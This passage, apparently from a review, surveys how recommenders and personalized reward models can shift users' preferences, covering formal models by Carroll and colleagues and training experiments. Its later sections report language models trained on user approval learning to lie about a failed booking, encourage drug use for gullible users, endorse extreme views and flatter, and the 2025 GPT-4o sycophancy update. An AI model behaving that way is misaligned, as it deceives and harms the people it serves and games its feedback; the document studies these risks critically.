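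The gap was almost as large, 3.43 against 2.88, when people saw the number only after the episode. The number may therefore have influenced only how they turned their enjoyment into a rating, without changing how much they enjoyed watching. When the researchers described the system as an early test version, the gap shrank to 0.25 points and could have been chance, so people weren't simply copying any number they saw.

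In another of their experiments, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions that the researchers had raised or lowered by up to 1.5 points. Ratings moved by an average of 0.35 points for each point of change in the prediction. The journal article that followed, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013), also describes the effect as continuous and linear.

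This makes a system look more accurate than it is. If a displayed prediction is one point too high, the person's rating is also 0.35 points too high, so the measured error is only 0.65 points. The system also learns more slowly. If it corrects its estimate by a tenth of the measured error after each rating, it needs eleven ratings to halve its real error, instead of the seven it would need without the bias. Repeated ratings still bring the estimate closer to the truth because the bias is smaller than the original error.

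*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) found that using algorithms to remove the bias from ratings after they are collected is very problematic, probably because the bias differs between users and items. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that graphical displays distort ratings less than numbers do, though none of the displays they tested removed the bias. Asking for the rating before showing any prediction is more reliable, but real services don't always do this. The film site MovieLens displays personalized predictions next to films, according to *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), so some of the apparent agreement between its users and its predictions may come from the display.

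### How long the effects last

The trials measured different outcomes at different times, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable. Their last measurements do show how little evidence there is on duration:

| Exposure | Last measurement | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday conversations with relationship-seeking models | At the end of the four weeks | A stronger wish for AI companionship |
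| One session with a relationship-seeking model | About a month later | No detectable difference in that wish |
| One conversation about a dilemma, with no persuasive aim | Minutes later, after a new dilemma | No detectable shift in values |
| Five minutes of directed argument | 14 to 16 days later | Shifts of about 0.7 and 1.5 points out of 9, perhaps partly noise |
| One displayed prediction | Immediately | No later measurement |

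Only the moral-judgment experiment found a change that lasted after contact with the system ended. The four-week trial is much larger and better controlled, but participants answered its final questions on the last day of use, so it is unknown whether the wish for companionship persists after a month without the model.

The two experiments with short conversations differ in several ways, any of which could explain why one effect lasted and the other didn't. Teng and colleagues gave their chatbot a direction and asked about the same misdeeds again, so people could remember an argument or their earlier answer. Rahman and colleagues gave the models no direction and changed both the dilemma and the questionnaire items before the last measurement. An experiment could separate these explanations by assigning people to directed or undirected conversations, then asking half of each group about the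 same case and half about a new one.

None of these trials trained a personalized reward on its participants and followed what happened as it kept learning. Adomavicius and colleagues came closest in a further experiment with 197 people. A recommender used each person's ratings to predict how much they would like a television show they hadn't seen. The researchers raised the displayed prediction by 1.5 points for some people and lowered it by 1.5 for others, and the two groups' ratings differed by about half a point. The experiment ended before the biased ratings could affect the next recommendation. In the four-week trial, the model's warmth stayed at its assigned strength however people rated it.

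A trial of the full loop could give every participant a personalized reward after the first week, then update it from new feedback for half of them and freeze it for the rest. All participants would judge the same set of answers at the start, at the end and again after a few weeks without the assistant. With about 400 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the groups in how those judgments changed. Because both groups would judge the same answers, such a difference couldn't arise just because the updated assistant gave better ones.

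## Formal models of a reward that can change the preferences it measures

A trial of the full loop could show that updating a personalized reward changes people, but not whether the algorithm scores better by changing them or whether the change is good for them. Researchers address both questions with formal models that treat the person's preferences as part of the environment the system acts on. They then work out what a system would do if it perfectly maximized a given score.

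### A scorer who can change

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores every step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For Petra's assistant, the state could be her accounts and the conversation so far, and an action could be an answer. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over an optimization horizon of H steps.

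The dynamic-reward Markov decision process of Carroll and colleagues adds a set of mental states that the person can be in, each with its own reward function. The transition rule gives the probability of each combination of next state and next mental state, so an answer can change both Petra's accounts and her preferences. Any of her reward functions can be used to score any step, so the answers she gets in June can be scored by the reward function she had in April, even if she is happy with them by June.

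In this model, a person's reward function in a given mental state is whatever the best available learning method would infer from her in that state. If the method can't separate a mood or a false belief from a preference, a change of mood counts as a change of reward. Carroll and colleagues accept this because they doubt that any method will remove all such errors.

Under one definition, a policy influences a user if it changes the probabilities of the user's later mental states compared with a policy that always does nothing. A score creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximizes it influences the user, even as an accidental side effect. Randomized trials make a similar comparison between groups, but it is often unclear what doing nothing would mean for a real product. Researchers studying social media feeds have compared them with posts in chronological order, with random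 posts, and with no platform at all.

### When influence pays

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or do nothing, which leaves him with his ordinary views or returns him to them. The two versions of Bob score these actions differently:

| Who is scoring | Conspiracy content | Doing nothing |
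|---|---|---|
| Bob with his ordinary views | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

The scores for doing nothing come from an appendix, where Carroll and colleagues give the numbers for a second example they call mathematically identical to the first.

Suppose the system maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each moment. This is the real-time objective, and recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to it. The first piece of conspiracy content scores −100, because Bob still has his ordinary views. Every later piece scores 100. Over H steps, the total is

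−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

Doing nothing earns 10 × H over a horizon of H steps. Over two steps, influence earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, influence earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30, and over ten steps the totals are 800 and 100. Even with the 10 points per step for doing nothing, influence still earns more once the horizon exceeds two steps.

This result depends on comparing scores given by two different versions of Bob. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense, and choices between answers can't settle the dispute. Suppose we subtract 100 from both of the conspiracy theorist's scores, making them 0 and −200. Choices in the Bradley-Terry model depend only on the difference between scores, so he still picks conspiracy content as often as before. But influence now earns a total of −100 however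 long it continues, so doing nothing is always better. A developer who learns a separate reward for each mental state from comparisons alone can't tell which set of scores is right.

Ratings show how high a person's scores are overall, so the system can gain by making her a more generous rater. Suppose Petra usually rates plain help 5 and flattery 0. Flattery puts her in a generous mood, in which she rates plain help 25 and flattery 20. Plain help returns her to normal. In both moods, she prefers plain help by 5 points. Yet ten plain answers earn 50 points, while nine flattering answers followed by a plain one earn 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Carroll and colleagues use these scores, in a more abstract example, to show that the real-time objective can favour an action that every version of a person opposes.

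Bob can't protect himself by objecting more strongly. He could rate the first piece of conspiracy content −1,000 because he expects nine more to follow, but the conspiracy theorist could exaggerate too, and each could keep making his scores more extreme in response to the other.

### Keeping people as they were

Judging every step by the preferences the person had at the start seems safer. Under this initial-reward objective, influencing Bob would earn −100 × H and doing nothing would earn 10 × H, so the system does not influence him.

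But suppose the developer learns the reward after Bob has already become a conspiracy theorist. Every piece of conspiracy content now scores 100 and every step without one scores −100, so the system keeps showing him conspiracy content. If Bob loses interest on his own, the system tries to revive it, because the reward still reflects his old preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning the reward every few months may not help, because if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist until then, he will give the same feedback as before.

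Lock-in can also stop people from discovering new preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a player at first enjoys only delivering finished soups, but comes to enjoy any job more by doing it. If she puts an onion in a pot, she will start to like that job and deliver fewer soups. A robot that maximizes reward based on her initial preferences therefore benefits from blocking her way to the onions.

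Maximizing the initial reward doesn't reliably preserve the initial preferences. Suppose a man wants to drink two glasses of water a day but always drinks one glass less than he aims for. He drinks one and scores his day −1. An assistant can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. Under his original preferences, he would score the new day 0, so the initial reward rises. But he no longer has those preferences, and because he is now anxious and still short of his target, he scores the same day −5 and remains permanently unhappy.

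Developers could run into this problem if they learned a personalized reward once and then trained an assistant to maximize it over long simulated conversations. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot whose user at first approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot would learn to encourage them, even if he would later have come to question them.

### Why the mathematics can't pick the judge

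Ordinary Bob wants the system never to show conspiracy content, while Bob the conspiracy theorist wants it always to show it, so no policy is best for both. Carroll and colleagues call a decision process normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

Most people would side with ordinary Bob. In the second example, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to work out when she is tired and scrolling on her phone. Tired Diana scores a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. After she has exercised, she scores nudges 100 and their absence −100, even for times when she is tired. These numbers match Bob's, but many people would now side with Diana as she is after the system has influenced her. Any general rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so a system that follows it will either turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist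 or fail to nudge Diana to exercise.

A developer who adds the person's mental state, such as mood, to the reward's inputs must still decide which mental state to use, so the problem remains. Using the current one gives the real-time objective, which favours influencing Bob.

Carroll and colleagues also prove that an ordinary decision process can represent any objective a developer chooses, if its state includes the whole history. Because the framework can express every answer to the question of whose evaluation counts, it provides no grounds for choosing among them.

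### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives on a set of small examples. Besides Bob and Diana, the examples include Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would dislike a poet's life and score each step of it −10. The table shows what the best policy does if Bob starts with his ordinary views, Diana starts tired, and Derek starts ambitious.

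| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob and Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Influence | Leave alone |
| Final | The person at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leave alone | Influence |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been at each moment without the system | Leave alone | Influence |
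| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the system may not influence them | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic | The person now, counting only the next step | Leave alone | Influence |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen by the developer | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which can veto | Leave alone | Leave alone |

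Final reward is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight. But it gives the system more reason to influence Bob than the real-time objective does. A single step is enough to create this incentive, because the converted Bob scores his conversion 100, while an unconverted Bob scores inaction 10. In Derek's case, the best policy stops encouraging him just before the end, presumably so that he admires poets when he makes the final evaluation.

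Standard training on human comparisons resembles the final-reward objective, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. If a whole answer counts as one step, the same training resembles the myopic objective instead. In either case, flattery can influence the people giving feedback.

Scoring by natural shifts avoids lock-in because the preferences used for scoring change as the person's would have changed anyway. But it doesn't prevent influence. Derek would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, so the assistant is still scored by his ambitious preferences and pushes him into poetry. The constrained objective does prevent influence, but it also forbids the assistant to teach Petra bookkeeping if that would change what she wants.

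A developer who privileges one version of a person has to know which version is right. Some philosophers would choose an ideal observer, such as a fully informed and impartial version of the person. Nobody can collect feedback from an ideal observer, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that a learning method could reconstruct one from ordinary, inconsistent feedback. Even if the developer chooses the right version, the assistant may still influence the person. For example, if ambitious Derek is the privileged version, the assistant still makes him a poet who hates his life.

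Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is meant to avoid choosing one version of a person over another. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as having no system. Among these policies, ParetoUD selects one that nobody could improve for one version without making it worse for another. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both think remaining undecided is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career.

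However, a policy fails if even one version of the person objects to it, while doing nothing always passes. Teaching Petra bookkeeping would fail the test if, during a miserable first week, she wished she had never started. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful. Their examples prove that each failure is possible, but don't show how often it would happen with real people, whose reward functions may differ much less than the two Bobs'.

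### Longer and shorter horizons

A system with a short horizon has less reason to influence users. The short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and it removes the incentive for influence that first requires a large loss of reward, as in Bob's first two steps.

Carroll and colleagues prove a partial converse for a world without randomness, where a person has two possible reward functions and the change between them is irreversible. If the best average reward per step is higher after influence than without it, influence is optimal under the real-time objective over every sufficiently long horizon, because the continuing gain eventually outweighs the one-time loss. If changing Petra's preferences lost 100 points on one answer and gained one point on each answer after that, the total gain would exceed the loss after just over 100 answers.

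But a short horizon can also leave out the harm that influence causes. Clickbait gets a click now but makes readers distrust the site later. A system that counts only the next click will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. A longer horizon could in turn let a recommender learn to make viewers dependent, which takes too many steps for a system with a short horizon to learn.

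Influence may even pay only over medium horizons. Suppose Petra's assistant must choose between plain and reassuring answers and keep to that style. Plain answers score 1 each. The first two reassuring answers annoy her and score −10 each, and later ones score 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time. The totals, which come from another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, are:

| Number of answers counted | Plain | Reassuring |
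|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Reassurance is the best choice only if the system counts between 6 and 15 answers. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is best whenever the number of steps is odd and never when it is even, though they regard such cases as contrived. Without knowing how a particular kind of influence affects reward over time, a developer can't tell whether lengthening the horizon will encourage or discourage it.

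It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. A recommender may pick one video at a time but choose the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. If its developers keep retraining it on the results of its own choices, and its predictions become accurate enough, it approaches the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would have found. Likewise, an assistant that picks each answer by the predicted chance that Petra will still be a subscriber next month has a horizon of a month, even though it plans only one answer at a time.

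### Philosophers on changing selves

Derek's story adapts one from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines someone who wanted above all to be a poet when he was young, and wanted this even if he later stopped caring about it. Now that he no longer cares, few people would say he has a reason to write poems for his younger self's sake. But if a desire stops giving us a reason to act once it is past, it is hard to see why a desire we don't yet have should give us one now. Parfit uses this argument against the idea that a rational person should give equal weight to desires from every part of life. He contrasts that idea with present-aim theory, the view that people should act on the aims they have now. Carroll and colleagues compare present-aim theory to the initial-reward objective.

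One reply is that the older man ignores his old desire because he has changed his mind, perhaps for good reasons, and not because the desire is past. He has not yet rejected his future desires. On this view, an assistant should ask why a preference changed. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later orders it to help her buy some. Her old request no longer applies if she has reconsidered, but it may still apply if she is merely hungry, like many people in the Amsterdam snack experiment.

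Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) also looks at how a preference arose. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this kind of preference adaptive because it adjusts to what is available without the person intending it to. Satisfying such a preference is poor evidence that the person is well off. If Petra's assistant offers only short answers and she stops wanting long ones, her contentment doesn't show that short answers serve her well.

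But adjusting to limits is often sensible. A pianist with an injured hand who comes to love conducting isn't deceiving herself. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences as rational and would use the person's own appraisal to tell good ones from bad. That test works for the pianist because her injury didn't change how she appraises her life, but an assistant that can change what Petra wants may also change her appraisal.

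L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices can't be judged in advance at all. People considering becoming a parent, or a vampire in Paul's thought experiment, can't know what it will be like, and the experience will change the preferences they would use to judge it. The usual method of assigning a value to each outcome and picking the best therefore fails. Critics can answer that this ignorance is a matter of degree. Petra can ask former treasurers how they found the job, even if their answers don't show how she will find it.

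L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein later proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged judge afterwards that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulated person may also be pleased with the result, as the converted Bob is. He would require people to approve of the nudge both beforehand and afterwards. ParetoUD extends this condition to every version of the person and every step.

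In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew argues that people can choose rationally even when the choice will change them, and that they should do so by taking a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. In a simplified version with two equally weighted selves, ordinary Bob and converted Bob, a step of doing nothing scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, and a step of conspiracy content scores −0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 0. Converting Bob scores higher unless ordinary Bob has more than about 65% of the weight.

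So the outcome depends on the weights, and the method needs an independent way to set them. Carroll and colleagues add that people who reassess their weights at every decision may make plans they don't keep. If each Bob gives himself a weight of 70%, doing nothing scores higher on ordinary Bob's average, while more conspiracy content scores higher on the converted Bob's. The average was meant to resolve this disagreement. There may also be some double counting, because ordinary Bob's score of −100 already reflects what he thinks of becoming a happy conspiracy theorist.

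### Limits on how preferences may develop

A developer could also set limits on how a system may change people, instead of looking for the right judge. Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose this in *Constructive Alignment*, a paper for a January 2026 workshop on machine ethics. They start from the view that interaction always shapes preferences, so an assistant can't be neutral and has to use its influence responsibly.

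Their model divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. It treats beliefs separately from preferences. It also separates what the AI system does from how the product presents it, because designers decide on the layout of a screen while a learned policy chooses the answers. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, subject to five constraints:

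- Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers.
- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the person is when looking back from the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast preferences may move away from a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity forbids making the factual beliefs behind a preference less accurate, on average.
- Empowerment asks the system to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

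Bob's and Diana's cases have the same scores, but a test of epistemic integrity could distinguish them. Conspiracy content makes Bob's beliefs less accurate, whereas a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana about anything. The test requires somebody to decide which beliefs are false, which is easy for beliefs about a bookkeeping rule and much harder for many political claims.

The other constraints are easier to satisfy in unwelcome ways. On its own, reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, because the converted Bob approves of his conversion in retrospect. Inner coherence measures only how much the layers conflict. If Petra values careful accounts but would rather watch television, an assistant could remove this conflict by helping her study or by persuading her that accounts don't matter. Kanwal and Tran clearly intend the assistant to support the deeper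 commitment, but their formula doesn't require it.

Bounded influence comes closest to a rule that engineers could apply. At each step, the developer measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline policy. Both the largest distance and the sum of the distances must stay under a cap. Researchers have already tested in simulation a related penalty on preference shifts.

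Suppose Petra's liking for reassurance would stay at 4 out of 10 without an assistant, but would rise to 5, 6 and 7 over three months with one. The distances from the baseline are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, so a limit of 5 on the total would rule the assistant out. If the baseline were instead a kind human tutor who would have had the same effect, all the distances would be zero and the assistant would pass. Because the formula compares expected values, an assistant that was equally likely to move her to 1 or to 7 would also pass, since the average is still 4.

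The choice of baseline therefore largely determines what counts as acceptable influence. *Constructive Alignment* allows the baseline to vary by setting and suggests a human tutor as the baseline for education. It acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve serious harm, as with addiction or discrimination. But if an assistant may steer people away from harmful preferences, someone must decide which preferences are harmful and what should replace them. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the model can't determine which changes are improvements. They also don't specify how large each limit should be or how to measure most of the quantities, and they haven't tested the proposal on people or in simulation.

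Their defence is that designers make these choices anyway, and that stating them lets others examine and dispute them. This is a fair point against a developer who claims only to give people what they want, but it leaves open who should have the authority to choose. A company may prefer a baseline that permits profitable habits, and a government may prefer one that permits its own views. Petra could set the limits herself, but limits set in April may bind her in June to wishes she has good reason to abandon, as Alice's request might. If she can revise them in June, the assistant may by then have influenced how she revises them.

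## Simulations and training experiments in which a system influences its users

In the formal models, a system can earn more reward by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but a system that learns by trial and error may never discover this. Researchers have trained recommenders and language models on simulated people to test whether training leads to such influence.

### Tastes that follow recommendations

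Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe a person's preferences and each item by lists of numbers, one for each feature. They scale every list to length 1, so only its direction matters. The person's rating of an item is the inner product p · q, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. It is 1 if preferences and item point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After each recommendation, the preferences change to

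p + η × (p · q) × q

rescaled to length 1, where η is the person's sensitivity. An item she likes pulls her preferences towards it, and an item she dislikes pushes them away.

Suppose a song has two features, calm and rhythm. Petra's preferences are (0.50, 0.87), and her music service plays a purely calm song, (1, 0), which she rates 0.50. With a sensitivity of 0.2, the song adds 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10 to her preference for calm. Rescaling (0.60, 0.87) gives (0.57, 0.82), so she would now rate the song 0.57. After ten plays she would rate it 0.96, and her preference for rhythm would have fallen from 0.87 to 0.27.

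A service can therefore maximize ratings with very little information about Petra. It can pick any song she likes even slightly and keep playing it. In this example, her ratings summed over all plays fall only about 2.5 short of a perfect total, in which every rating is 1, however long the service continues. If the service plays each user the song in its catalogue nearest to their tastes, users with similar tastes all converge on the same song. Dean and Morgenstern call this loss of variety "mode collapse".

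They also look for a way to keep preferences unchanged. Always playing the closest song fails, because Petra's taste moves all the way to it. Choosing at random between songs on either side of her taste can work, because the pulls cancel out on average, provided her sensitivity declines over time. If the two songs are each 30 degrees from her taste, she rates them 0.87, which is 0.13 less per play than the near-perfect ratings she would eventually give a repeated song. The service also has to learn her original taste, and every song it plays to do so changes that taste a little.

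The model assumes that enjoying something strengthens the taste for it. Dean and Morgenstern note that boredom has the opposite effect, and in the four-week trial of warm and cold assistants, people's ratings of the warm ones fell. If Petra tires of repetition, she will stop using a service that keeps playing her the same song.

### Penalizing departures from a baseline

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates a recommender with a different incentive to influence users, since it can get more engagement from people whose choices are predictable. Users' preferences lie on a circle, mostly near 130 degrees at the start, and users gradually adopt preferences they expect the recommender to satisfy. The researchers made users choose less randomly in some parts of the circle, so the recommender gains by moving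 them there.

The method has three steps:

1. Fit a model of people to records of past recommendations and choices. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates their next preferences. A formula similar to the Bradley-Terry model turns these into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match what people chose.
2. Simulate how preferences would develop under a new recommender by adding each predicted choice to the history and repeating. Running the simulation with random recommendations gives what the researchers call natural preference shifts.
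3. Train the new recommender on three scores added together. They rate the chosen items by the user's current preferences, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have had with random recommendations.

The departure from a baseline is the items' score under current preferences minus their score under the baseline preferences. Adding the three scores with equal weights is equivalent to subtracting a third of a point from engagement for each point of departure from either baseline. An item that suits only the preferences the recommender has created therefore scores much lower.

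The researchers first trained recommenders directly on the simulated users, without the fitted model:

| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic recommender | Long-horizon recommender | Long-horizon recommender with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender scored highest when measured by the preferences it had produced, but the same items would have had almost no value to users under their initial preferences. The myopic recommender, which considered only the next step, shifted users' preferences less, but still considerably. The penalty removed most of the departure but reduced engagement by about 30%, which is more than the "slight expense" the paper describes. The penalized recommender also served users' initial preferences better than their current ones, so it was partly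 serving preferences they no longer held.

A developer can't train on people's true preferences, so any real use would depend on the fitted model. When the researchers trained the penalized recommender on the fitted model, it did nearly as well, scoring 5.48 by current preferences and 5.61 by initial ones. But the model underestimated the harm done by the unpenalized recommender. It predicted scores of 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by natural preferences, while the true scores were −0.08 and −1.09. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, so it could help a developer choose between them, but it would be less reliable for deciding whether one is safe enough to release.

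Using the wrong choice formula did little damage in the simulation, but with real people, researchers don't know the true preferences and so can't check against them. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains recommenders on a newer model of users. When the researchers changed five-star ratings in a user's history to one star, the model's predicted interest in related items fell sharply. This is a good test of whether the model takes account of a user's history, but not of whether it can predict how a month of recommendations would change the user. The paper calls the model a useful proxy rather than an oracle.

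The choice of baseline is also questionable. Random recommendations stand in for having no recommender, but they still come from a particular catalogue. If 90% of the films are documentaries, the "natural" shift may be toward documentaries. Long-term users' preferences have also already changed. Carroll and colleagues propose estimating the original preferences from later choices, which again relies on the fitted model.

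The penalty also applies to influence that people would welcome. Suppose good bookkeeping lessons would score 9 by Petra's later preferences but 3 by each of the two baselines, a total of 15, while plain answers would score 6 by all three, a total of 18. The penalized assistant would never teach her. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which discusses robots that adapt to their users, suggests that influence may be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. The penalty doesn't account for any of these conditions. It is easier to defend as a warning that prompts a closer look, one of the uses Carroll and colleagues propose, than as a training rule.

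Live tests usually measure only the first row of the table. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a deployed video recommender trained on users' own behaviour. Watch time rose by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for a version trained on a reward model. The paper argues that user feedback reflects real preferences and so reduces reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in ways its designers didn't intend. Real feedback avoids errors in the reward model, but watch time reflects what people want after weeks of recommendations, so a gain could come from better videos or from changes in what viewers want.

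### Training a language model on thumbs up

A recommender chooses from a catalogue, while a language model can write whatever earns approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. Other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, training made the approved replies more likely and the disapproved ones less likely, and the process began again. The researchers used four settings:

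| Setting | What tended to earn approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good first experience, which the simulation provided | To leave out the risks |
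| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The model had gone through safety training and behaved well at the start in nearly all cases. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In the first setting, the researchers also tried a more realistic mix of users, in which only 2% approved of harmful support. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or over-reliant on the chatbot. The other users were independent and disapproved of harmful support. The trained model encouraged the 2% and gave the rest ordinary advice. It did so even in a version that didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible, so it could evidently use other cues.

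The remedies worked poorly. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying and instead began to discourage people from travelling in ways that were harder to notice, such as mentioning the weather. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change.

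Williams and colleagues didn't test real users, and they chose settings where they expected trouble. Their argument requires only a small minority of users who reward bad advice, which seems plausible. The model must also be able to recognize those users.

### When the model can't tell who wants flattery

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the emotional reactions of simulated users. They varied the share of users who secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were to blame for a conflict. Forum members had judged half of the posters at fault.

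The model originally endorsed about 34% of the posters who were at fault, and this rate stayed the same when training included no validation-seekers. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers among the training users raised the rate by about 3 to 4 points. Across the runs with about a quarter or half validation-seekers, the rate rose by 11 points even when posters asked to be told if they were wrong, compared with 13 points when they made no request.

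After training, the model was more likely to endorse posters whether or not they were at fault, but it hadn't become worse at telling the two groups apart. Before training, it endorsed 34% of posters who were at fault and 61% of those who weren't. If it distinguished the groups as well as before, a rise to 47% in the first group should come with a rise to about 73% in the second. With a quarter of users seeking validation, the rate in the second group rose to between 67% and 78%.

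When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the results looked more like those of Williams and colleagues. The model endorsed at least 96% of the people who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with people who had other goals. A profile or memory store can also supply information about a user's goals, so personalization could confine flattery to the people who reward it while making it more extreme for them.

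Standard benchmarks missed much of this too. Scores on a common sycophancy test moved by no more than about 4 points, while endorsement of posters who were at fault rose by 6 to 25 points. Other groups have released models after similar training, and six of these were usable. When posters who were at fault had asked for honesty, five of the six also endorsed them more often than their original versions did. Those models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

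Giving a model personal details about a user can make it more or less agreeable, depending on its role. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) added invented personal details to prompts for nine models, without further training. The replies became more emotionally validating. The models also questioned the user's view of the problem more often when giving personal advice, but became more open to the user's position in debates. In longer debates, one model abandoned its position significantly more often when its opponent's arguments drew on personal experience.

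### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

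OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good, and people in a small live trial liked the model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users responded well. The live trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured much the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and may block a release based on testers' impressions. The choice of test matters a good deal, given the results of Zhang and colleagues.

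The episode makes it more plausible that approval from real users can push a widely used model towards flattery, as PRISM-X also found on a smaller scale. We can't tell from it how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also used the ratings to train one model for all users, rather than to learn a separate reward for each person. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

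*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. That should help with answers people come to regret, but it also lengthens the optimization horizon, which in the formal models can reward a system for making people easier to satisfy.

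### Using a weakness or changing a want

None of this shows that a language model changed what anyone wanted. In the drug example, each conversation contained a single reply, and the simulated user's rule for approving it was fixed before the model wrote anything. The users in Zhang and colleagues' experiment also had fixed goals. In both cases, the model learned what users already rewarded. In the booking example, the model gave users a false belief, but they still wanted a ticket. The undecided users come closest to an induced preference shift, because the model's advice could change what they did and how they rated later replies. But the researchers had decided in advance that the harmful act would feel good to these users. OpenAI's accounts describe how the model behaved but don't measure whether its users changed.

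Preferences change in the recommender simulations only because the researchers wrote equations that make them change. The simulations can show whether training produces a recommender that exploits such changes, but not whether real people's preferences would change that way.

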